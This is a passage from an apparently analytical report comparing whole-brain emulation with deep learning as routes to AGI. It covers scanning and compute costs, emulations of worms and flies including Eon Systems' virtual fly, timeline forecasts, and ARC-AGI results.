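| Complete map at $1 per neuron | $86 billion | Calculated from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* |
| Complete map at $100 per neuron | $8.6 trillion | Calculated from Zanichelli and colleagues |

The $4 billion estimate assumes microscopes that match LICONN's resolution at 56 times its speed. It also leaves out the cost of testing on animals whether the scan captures the right information. A mistake discovered after a human scan could not be corrected, because the brain would no longer exist.

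### Why a map does not give the strengths

A connectome is like a wiring diagram without the values of its components. The strength of a synapse depends on how readily the sending neuron releases its chemical signal, how much it releases, and how many receptors of each type the receiving neuron has. How easily a neuron fires depends on the ion channels in its membrane. Electron microscopy captures tissue at a single moment, so it can't record signal release or firing, and different types of receptor look alike in its images.

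Some of this information is visible under a microscope. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of connections in living slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. This is the best evidence that researchers could infer strength from anatomy, but it comes from one type of connection in one region. It also doesn't cover chemicals that spread through the tissue and alter many neurons at once. Chemists have found 500 to 850 small proteins called peptides in the mouse brain. About half are probably signals of this kind, and a wiring diagram doesn't show where they go.

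Researchers could instead record the living brain and adjust the model until its activity matches the recording. No method can do this for a whole mammalian brain. In people, a fine probe inserted during surgery has recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

Researchers would also need to stimulate neurons, because more recording alone would not always reveal how strongly they are connected. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and a third neuron then receives a total input of 3. The connection strengths could be 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0, and recording cannot distinguish these possibilities. Making A fire alone would distinguish them. In animals, researchers do this with optogenetics, which adds light-sensitive proteins to chosen neurons so that a flash of light can switch them on or off. Ethical and practical barriers currently rule this out in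 people.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn the relation between structure and function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply it to human scans. The proposal is sensible, but the relation would have to hold across species and for types of neuron that the small animals may not have.

### Running the copy

A simple model of a neuron needs very little computation. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the neuron's voltage drains a little at each step, rises with new input, and resets to zero after reaching a threshold. If the voltage keeps 90% of its value each step and the threshold is 1, an input of 0.4 per step raises the voltage to 0.4, 0.76 and then 1.084, so the neuron fires on the third step. An input of 0.09 per step never makes it fire, because the voltage levels off at 0.9.

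The more detailed of the two human models that Zanichelli and colleagues analyse is based on equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. It tracks the ion channels that produce each spike, and divides every neuron into five compartments with their own voltages. Its synapses grow temporarily weaker or stronger with use. With 10,000 steps per second of brain time, the calculation is as follows:

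- 86 billion neurons at 3.45 million FLOP per second each need about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
- 170 trillion synapses at 8 FLOP per step each need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
- The total is still about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, because the synapses account for 98% of it.

This is 14,000 times Carlsmith's figure. Sustaining it for a year would take about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly as much as the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025. The number of synapses is uncertain, and the highest estimates would make the total about six times larger.

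Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 67 trillion ordinary FLOP per second, so the emulation would need roughly 200,000 of them to run at the speed of a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, which started with 100,000 H100s, could run it, since its theoretical peak is over 10²⁰ FLOP per second. But that peak depends on circuits that multiply dense tables of numbers, and a brain's connections are sparse and irregular. Without those circuits, the cluster provides about half the computing power the emulation needs.

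Memory is a harder limit than arithmetic. At 16 bytes per synapse, the model's state takes up about 2.7 petabytes. About 34,000 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it. But the simplest program reads every synapse at every step, which moves 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so this would take nine million chips, and their arithmetic circuits would be idle about 98% of the time.

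Artificial networks largely avoid this problem because a chip can fetch each weight once and use it for a whole batch of examples. An emulated brain has a single stream of experience, and each synapse has its own changing state, so the chip can't reuse one fetch across a batch.

A better program would update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire about once a second on average, each synapse would be updated about once a second instead of 10,000 times. Each update takes more work, perhaps 100 FLOP, because the program has to calculate how the synapse has changed since the last spike. The synapses would then need only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this approach to reduce the total by several orders of magnitude. But the program would still have to update their detailed neurons at every step, which takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so the approach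 can't reduce the total for a human brain by more than a factor of about 47.

After that saving, fewer than 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, but holding the synapses would still take 34,000. The forum memo, which adds an allowance for long-term learning, estimates 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Its lower figures assume that the copy would work without most of its weakest synapses, which nobody has tested at this scale. The chips also have to exchange spikes up to 10,000 times a second, and links between chips are improving slowly. Over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has grown 3-fold every two years, memory speed 1.6-fold, and link speed 1.4-fold.

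### A body for the copy

A brain without input soon stops working normally, so an emulation also needs senses, muscles and surroundings, which can all be virtual. Opinions differ on how closely these must resemble the originals. People adapt their movements to the length and weight of their own limbs, and hormones from the rest of the body constantly affect mood and motivation. But people who lose limbs or receive cochlear implants remain themselves and keep their memories. For intellectual work, a rough body with working eyes, ears and hands might be enough if the copy could learn to use it.

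### Whether copying needs a theory of intelligence

Supporters of WBE see it as a way around the hardest question in AI. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain requires little understanding of the system as a whole. It requires a database of the brain's low-level details and "knowledge of the local update rules that change brain states from moment to moment", but not an account of how those details produce intelligence or consciousness.

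Copying a brain wouldn't require understanding how it thinks, just as someone who writes software to imitate an old games console doesn't have to know how to play chess to run its chess program. But the programmer does have to know exactly what every instruction of the console's processor does, and neuroscientists don't yet have the equivalent knowledge of the brain. They know fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over a few milliseconds, but much less about how the neuron itself changes over time.

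A theory of what the brain is computing would also save a great deal of work, because it could show which details matter and which are by-products of being made of cells. It would help diagnose faults too. If the first human emulation produced only seizures, the cause could be a wrong rule, a missing molecule or a systematic error in trillions of synaptic strengths, and a team without a theory would have little idea where to look.

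### Why a copy without plasticity cannot learn

Brains change on several timescales. A synapse that has just been active may weaken or strengthen for a few seconds. Changes that develop over minutes and last for hours or longer are probably the main basis of memory. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones.

The human brain models whose requirements Zanichelli and colleagues estimate include at most the synaptic changes that fade within seconds. Such a copy would start with all the memories stored in its wiring but could not form new ones. Henry Molaison, who lost much of his hippocampus to surgery in 1953, gives some idea of the result. He could hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he forgot new events within minutes. The copy would be worse off, because Molaison could still learn new physical skills. An LLM's weights also usually stay fixed in use,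 but it can refer back to everything in its prompt. The copy would have only its current activity and the last few seconds of synaptic changes, so it could not do a job that takes days.

Adding plasticity to an emulation requires knowing the rules by which synapses change. In one widely used rule, a synapse becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires up to tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. The simple version of this rule doesn't reproduce how real synapses respond to rapid bursts of spikes. Better versions exist, but researchers have little data to test them on, because the microscopy needed to image every synapse kills the tissue. Researchers can compare images of different brains, but they can't image every synapse in the same brain before and after it learns something.

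Small errors in these rules would also accumulate. If a rule strengthened synapses by 0.1% too much every hour, they would double in strength in 29 days. Real brains have processes that keep activity stable, and a copy would need those too. The rules probably differ much less between people than the wiring does, so researchers might have to discover them only once.

### How small animals could settle the question

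The most general objection to whole-brain emulation is that nobody knows how much detail it requires. A computer powerful enough to emulate a human brain is within reach if spikes and synaptic strengths are enough, but may never be if the positions of individual molecules matter. The most powerful computers can simulate the atoms of an ion channel for a few microseconds, while the channel may take a thousand times longer to open.

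Zanichelli and colleagues think experiments can show which details an emulation needs. They propose to record the activity of a small animal's brain, stimulate its neurons one by one, and then map the wiring and molecules of the same brain. Modellers could build an emulation with all the measured details, then remove one kind at a time to see when it stops predicting the animal's behaviour and responses to new stimulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts the cost for an animal with fewer than a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than scanning a human brain for emulation would cost.

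If an emulation of an animal's brain failed, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was a missing detail or poor measurements. Researchers have not yet recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even at low speed. A successful emulation would show how much detail is enough for that animal over the period tested. An emulated insect that behaved correctly for an hour would be strong evidence about how neurons respond, but weak evidence about the slow changes that let a person learn a profession over ten years.

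## How far brain emulation has got and when it could arrive

By late 2026, nobody had emulated an animal's brain well enough to reproduce the animal's normal range of behavior. There are complete wiring diagrams for a few small animals, and models that reproduce a few of their behaviors. Researchers measured some of the numbers in these models and guessed or fitted the others, in proportions that vary by animal.

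In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay accompanying the 2025 report on brain emulation, Schons explains that each species often needs its own recording methods. The table combines his figures with those of Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All | About 150 |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | All imaged, tracing unfinished | 70,000 to 80,000 |
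| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | Small local samples from patients |

Most of the larger recordings measure calcium levels, which rise inside a neuron when it is active. They usually take between 1 and 30 readings per second, too few to detect individual spikes in many types of neuron.

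### The worm

John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons. They pieced the map together from several worms, and researchers later found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, from ion channels to muscles. Researchers had measured only a small subset of the ion channels, so the project inferred the rest from other species. By 2018 its simulated neurons could make the body crawl, but the body sent no sensory signals back to them.

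BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, does send them back, but it includes only 136 of the 300 neurons. Its developers checked five neurons against electrical measurements and derived the values for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program then chose the properties of the synapses so that the activity of each pair of neurons was correlated about as strongly as in calcium recordings. The mean squared error of these correlations was 0.076, so a typical one was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The match is only weak evidence that the synapses are right, because the program adjusted them to produce it. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do, but BAAIWorm has no other behaviour to check.

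Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks, including LSTMs, on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the worms' biology. The networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the error keeps falling with more data as it did in their tests, predicting activity for about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks are simulations rather than emulations because no part of them corresponds to a synapse.

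In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues found that signals between neurons in a worm's head often took different routes from the ones its wiring predicted, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to emulate a worm from its wiring. They used light to activate the neurons one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The routes differed because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model yet includes the small proteins that carry many of these signals.

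### The fruit fly

The best evidence that wiring alone can reproduce some behaviour comes from a model of the fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It contains about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. The connections came from electron microscope images, from which software also predicted whether each one excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

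Almost everything else was a guess. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explains that every neuron had the same threshold, time constant and other electrical properties. Shiu and colleagues set a single constant for the whole brain by trial and error, and multiplied it by the number of synapses in each connection to get that connection's strength. If neuron A makes 20 excitatory synapses onto neuron C, and neuron B makes 5 inhibitory ones, a spike from A excites C four times as strongly as a spike from B inhibits it.

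When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the wiring to the neurons that control feeding. Touch-sensitive neurons on the antennae similarly activated the neurons for grooming. Schons writes that the activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The researchers fitted only one number for all the connections, which left little room to tune the model towards the right answer, so most of the match must have come from the wiring.

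However, these are short, inborn responses, and most of the model's brain was inactive during the test. Flies are also a favourable case. Mineault points out that their brains vary little between individuals and that wiring determines much of what they do, whereas a mammal's cortex depends far more on learning.

### Fish, mice and a model on the human scale

Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it performed behavioural tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. In March 2025 they released the recordings as ZAPBench, a test of how well a program can predict the fish's future neural activity. Schons expected the wiring diagram to be ready in 2026. Modellers could then check whether knowing the wiring improves the predictions, which is hard to do when the wiring and the recordings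 come from different animals. A network like Simeon's could also do well on the test, so a high score wouldn't show that a program is an emulation.

Researchers have modelled only parts of the mouse brain. Schons mentions a model of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex, while the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gives 230,000. Both figures probably refer to a model with a detailed core surrounded by simpler neurons. Researchers infer the connections in such models from statistics about cell types and distances, since nobody has traced all the region's connections.

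In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The model therefore has enough neurons to count as a whole brain but lacks the accurate connectome that the minimum conditions for an emulation require. It was a useful test of the computing, but the fact that it ran is no evidence that the wiring was correct.

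### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco company called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a body. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* describes the behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", and credits Shiu's earlier model with predicting motor behaviour at 95% accuracy. That figure is for a brain model without a body, so it doesn't measure how accurate Eon's fly is.

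A few days later Eon Systems published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team, which includes Shiu, had combined several existing models.

| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| How strongly taste and dust activate sensory neurons | Chosen by hand |
| Signals within the brain | Shiu's model, from the wiring |
| Vision | A separate model that combines wiring with training |
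| How brain activity sets speed, turning, grooming and feeding | A few output neurons, linked to the body by hand |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and commands to the body. If a leg touches sugar, the program activates taste neurons, the activity spreads through the wiring, and a motor neuron for the mouthparts starts the feeding movement. The wiring determines which sensory signals reach which output neurons, much as it did in Shiu's model without a body. But a real fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying commands from the brain to the rest of the nervous system, and Eon used only a handful, which it compares to a car's steering wheel and pedals. The controllers could already produce the walking movements, and the brain model's output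 determined when the body walked and which way it turned.

Eon calls the visual signals "decorative" because they hardly affected what the fly did. The company also warns that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour. Both statements describe the work fairly, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim of a complete emulation.

*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists asked for the data and asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's explanation strengthened their objections, and some accused the company of misleading people. According to The Decoder, Eon had released code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, which was the new part. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain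 emulation community* calls for agreed measures of success, so that a video isn't accepted in place of a test.

Lifelike movement is a poor test of a brain emulation, because a virtual fly doesn't need a fly's wiring to move well. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks, flies and steers by sight under the control of an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a model from two weeks after Eon's announcement, in which researchers used deep learning to make a neural network based on a worm's connectome control a fly's body. If training can make the wrong animal's wiring work, good control after training isn't evidence that the right wiring was responsible.

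### The male fly map and the games

The next demonstrations followed an advance in mapping. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced that Google, Janelia and others had published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The map includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the muscles and sensory signals back to the brain, so modellers can now try to trace a signal from the eye to the leg instead of linking output neurons to movements by hand.

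Within days, people on social media had connected the map to video games and posted fly brains that appeared to play Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. Others used the map to control a robot or trade cryptocurrency.

Mineault looked for the demonstrations' source code and concluded that most of those he could check did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it was overtrained on a single song, did not work on others and made little use of what it saw, so it had in effect memorised a sequence of movements. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which trained a flexible program to turn the connectome's activity into actions or used backpropagation to change its connections.

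A project of the last kind is deep learning with an unusual architecture, because the skill comes from gradient descent. Its developer could test what the fly's wiring adds by shuffling the connections at random and repeating the training. If the shuffled network plays just as well, the wiring added nothing. Mineault thinks some of these experiments may lead to real science, but getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop is still a research problem.

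### Forty years without a working worm

The usual objection to brain emulation is that scientists still can't emulate the worm C. elegans, even though they have had the wiring of its 300 neurons since 1986. On this view, emulating a human brain, which has almost 300 million times as many neurons, looks hopeless.

Schons replies that researchers don't have enough recordings of the worm's neurons. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current software can track. He says the best recordings capture about half the neurons in worms held still and fewer than a third in worms that move freely. The report he worked on gives a higher figure for freely moving worms, citing recordings of about 150 neurons, or half. Either way, nobody has recorded most of the worm's neurons at once. A small brain isn't necessarily easier to record than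 a larger one. Researchers have recorded a much larger share of the neurons in larval zebrafish, partly because the fish are transparent and can be held in gel without anaesthetic.

This is a good answer to the claim that the worm proves emulation impossible. Most of the worm's neurons also use graded signals instead of spikes, so it may be an unusually poor guide to other brains. But the answer also makes human emulation look harder. If a worm can't be emulated from its wiring without recordings of nearly every neuron, a person is unlikely to be either, and nobody expects to record nearly every neuron in a human brain. Existing methods take about 20 million readings per second from a mouse, and Schons estimates that a complete recording would need 14 billion per second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human.

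Emulating a human brain would therefore require inferring what neurons do from their structure and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. The worm remains a reason for doubt until someone shows that the approach works in a small animal.

### When a mouse and a human could follow

Schons gives the estimates below and describes them as optimistic. The mouse and human estimates assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons.

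| Brain | Cost | Date | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | About $100 million | Three to eight years away | None given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

On these figures, a human emulation could arrive any time from the late 2040s to the 2090s. The Allen Institute also estimates three to eight years for the small animals and a few decades for a human, but one of its scientists co-wrote the report with Schons, so its estimates aren't independent support.

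Cost estimates have recently fallen sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and require $7 billion to $21 billion of human proofreading. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million might be enough, mainly because software could do nearly all the proofreading. Nobody has yet shown this for a whole mouse brain. His estimate for a human brain also depends on further savings, because he calculates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

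Eon predicted much faster progress in The Decoder, with a mouse brain emulation within two years, by early 2028. The US National Institutes of Health aims to have scanned about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by then through its large mapping programme. Eon would have to map the rest itself or guess the wiring, and a model with guessed wiring would not be an emulation.

Schons's human emulation would also be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, not a copy of a particular person. Such a brain would be enough for AGI if it could learn. His essay includes changes in wiring in its requirements for an emulation. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 forum memo that is the source of some of the earlier scanning cost estimates, takes his late-2040s estimate to be for a brain with fixed connections. If that is right, an emulation able to hold a job would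 arrive even later.

### Whether AGI would arrive first

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AGI will arrive differ by decades and use different definitions. In July, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To qualify, a system must pass a long Turing test against expert questioners, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, but doesn't define it precisely.

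In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published a much slower forecast in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The paper defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

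If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, it will come about 15 years before even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, and at about the same time as his date for a mouse emulation. AGI and human emulation would arrive close together only on the slow AGI forecast. Half of an 80% chance is 40%, so the experts' figures imply roughly a 60% chance that AGI will not exist by 2050, though medians from a group can't strictly be multiplied together. An emulation finished in the late 2040s would then have a reasonable chance of being first, but one delayed by 20 to 50 years would come after both median dates.

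Emulation therefore depends on other AI research being slow and on brain research meeting a schedule that its own forecaster calls optimistic.

### Whether money or AI tools could change the order

Brain emulation is a tiny field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and the memo puts its annual funding in the low tens of millions of dollars. AI receives hundreds of billions. According to the memo, spending on that scale would make emulation arrive sooner, but probably no one will provide it before AGI.

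A large budget would help most with scanning, because a laboratory can run thousands of microscopes at once. It would help less with working out how neurons change over days and weeks, because later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Neurons grown in a dish also need one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin. Investors would have to commit the money before anyone had shown that the method works in a fly or a fish.

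AI tools already trace neurons, and better ones could remove most of the remaining human labour. But Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process, because it has dozens of steps that must happen in order, and chemistry limits how fast many of them can go. The memo estimates that even after AGI, a human emulation would take at least six months if everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year. A cautious team would also want to scan several mice first.

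AI tools are also unlikely to make emulation arrive before AGI, because any tool good enough to cut decades from brain research would probably be close to AGI itself. Faster AI progress brings both dates forward, but it brings AGI's forward by more.

### Whether a copied mind would be safer

Some supporters would accept a delay, because they think an emulation would be a safer kind of AGI. Engineers don't know how to guarantee that a trained network will have the aims they intend. A faithful copy of a decent person would start with that person's values and could help oversee other AI systems. Schons became interested in emulation largely for this reason, though he has grown less certain of it as AI has advanced.

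The argument depends on the copy being faithful. According to the memo, small errors in an emulation could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane", since common drugs, lack of sleep and small genetic differences can all change how people think and feel. If a team used machine learning to fill in what it couldn't measure, training would make the copy work but not necessarily make it human. Eon's fly shows how easily this can happen, because its walk looked natural but did not come from its brain.

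An emulation would also be expensive to run. On the memo's assumptions, it would need 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour. Memory and communication would limit it to about five times human speed, so the work a person does in an hour would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled employee. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading LLM. Developers might reduce the cost by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, but that would be deep learning again, and the network might not copy it accurately.

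According to the memo, emulation would help most if governments stopped the development of more advanced AI but allowed brain research to continue. The memo puts the chance that this happens and emulations are useful at around 1%. That number is little more than a guess, but the scenario would require a great deal of political agreement.

### Whether the research could do harm

Other critics accept that a finished human emulation could be very valuable but still oppose the research. They argue that AI companies could use many partial findings about the brain long before anyone can emulate a whole human brain. A good model of how neurons learn, for example, might help engineers train networks on far fewer examples. Emulation research would then speed up the kind of AI it was supposed to make safer.

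Something similar happened with convolutional networks, which borrowed part of their design from studies of the cat's visual cortex in the 1950s and 1960s, without anyone first emulating a cat's brain. The Allen Institute sees the same prospect more favourably, and lists more accurate and efficient AI among the possible benefits of brain emulation.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Neuroscience has contributed few of the recent advances in deep learning, and the memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. But that estimate reflects how little neuroscience has helped AI so far, and the critics worry about a project that gets much further than any has yet.

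The risk also varies with the type of research. A wiring diagram of a mouse brain gives AI developers little they can use directly, but the rules by which its synapses change might give them a better way to train networks. Emulation researchers could map brains without studying the learning rules, but their emulations would then be unable to learn.

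## Whether deep learning will stall or be replaced

Brain emulation could reach AGI before deep learning only if deep learning slowed a great deal, and several prominent researchers expect it to. They think deep networks handle unfamiliar problems badly, need far more data than people do, and learn nothing lasting once training ends. Developers may also run short of text and electricity. Most of these critics would still use neural networks but build or train them differently.

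### Problems unlike the training data

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, makes the most developed case that deep learning handles unfamiliar problems poorly. "Future of AI", a chapter in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data, which gives good answers near its training examples and poor ones far from them. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network can only retrieve and blend what it has already stored. For example, early versions of ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. In a common trick question online, both weights are one kilo, and the model repeated the usual answer to that question.

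Chollet also argues that networks are bad at exact procedures. A network that learned to sort lists of five numbers needs retraining for lists of ten, while a few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length. He estimates that LLMs add numbers correctly only about 70% of the time without help from other software.

Both weaknesses are worst when a model has to answer immediately, because a network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. A reasoning model can write down intermediate results and read them back. To add 4,357 and 8,936, it can add 7 and 6 to get 13, write 3 and carry 1, then add 5 + 3 + 1, and so on. Each step is a small, familiar sum, even if the whole problem never appeared in training.

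### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a program handles new problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same hidden rule, and the program must apply that rule to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should be useless. According to Chollet, LLMs grew about 50,000-fold in scale between 2019 and 2025, but without added reasoning their score rose only from 0% to around 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with much more computation.

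ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzle test, came out in March 2025. People took five minutes per puzzle on average. The best models scored 3.0% in May 2025, and OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% in September 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet thought any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI. The improvement took less than six months. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the three scores between ARC-AGI-3's launch and GPT-6 Astra.

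| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch, as rescored | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the OpenAI model's reasoning from one move to the next. Constantin (2026) stresses this difference in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models, and it is still a large improvement on 7.8%.

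These results refute the strong form of Chollet's claim, that poor handling of novelty is "inherent to curve fitting" and no deep network can overcome it. They are compatible with the weaker claim that making LLMs larger is not enough by itself. Chollet attributes the improvement to what he calls test-time adaptation, in which a system searches or learns while it works on a problem. But o3 is a neural network with weights set by gradient descent, and GPT-6 Astra almost certainly is too, so their progress counts as progress in deep learning under the two-part definition.

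### What the scores leave open

The cost of the early results makes them harder to interpret. Chollet reports that o3 cost about $200 per puzzle when it scored 76% and over $20,000 per puzzle when it scored 88%, so a hundredfold increase in spending raised the score by 12 percentage points. A person paid $20 an hour could spend five minutes on a puzzle for less than $2. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficient use of experience to handle new situations, and he points out that a program could in principle solve the puzzles by testing every possible rule.

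The objection about cost was a good one in 2024, but it is much weaker now that costs have fallen sharply. Alberto reports that GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on the first two tests at a negligible cost per task. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 for $26,000 in total, about as much as o3 cost on a single puzzle at its most expensive setting.

It is harder to tell how much of Astra's success comes from search. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that Astra solved 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. This rules out blind trial and error within the game, but not an extensive search between moves, because a model can consider thousands of possibilities in its reasoning before it takes one action. The scores also don't measure how much Astra had practised on similar games during training.

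In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) draws a different lesson. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and rules. Astra's notes on the games contained such descriptions, including the lengths of mechanisms and what each control did, and Marcus calls this "extraordinarily" vindicating. The notes do support his view that symbols help. But if an ordinary network learned to write these descriptions, engineers may not need to build a separate symbolic component. Marcus acknowledges that outsiders don't know how Astra works.

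He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The games have fixed rules and a clear end, unlike most jobs. According to ASCII.jp, ARC Prize also says that a near-perfect score on its test is not proof of AGI.

### How much data a learner needs

Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, roughly a ten-thousandth as many. The gap is similar in games. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, estimates that the Go program AlphaGo Zero played 196 million games against itself, which would take a person 44,750 years at two hours a game. AlphaStar's training was equivalent to about 200 years of play, but at first it could play only one of StarCraft II's three factions, and only on maps it had trained on. Sublime concludes that deep networks are a poor basis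 for AGI, which he defines more demandingly, as an agent that surpasses people at any intellectual task.

LeCun makes a version of this argument that compares bytes instead of words. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes per second. That comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, the same as 30 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each. On this count a child learns from about as much data as an LLM, but of a different kind, and LeCun infers that text alone can't lead to human-level intelligence.

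The comparison is rough. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment earlier, and blind children also learn to speak and reason. People may also start with useful structure from evolution, in which case a network's training has to provide what people get from both evolution and childhood. Once pretrained, a model can learn some new tasks quickly, as when it infers an ARC rule from three or four examples.

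LeCun has proposed networks that learn mainly from video. His design, called a joint embedding predictive architecture, predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of a video rather than every pixel. Predicting every pixel of a tree in the wind would waste computation on the unpredictable movement of its leaves. The design is still a deep network trained by gradient descent.

The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, tests the claim about data by limiting networks to at most 100 million words of training text, about as many words as a child hears. A method that reached an LLM's general ability under that limit would show that the current need for data comes from the training method. Continued failure would be harder to interpret, because a child also sees, touches and acts.

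### Learning that lasts

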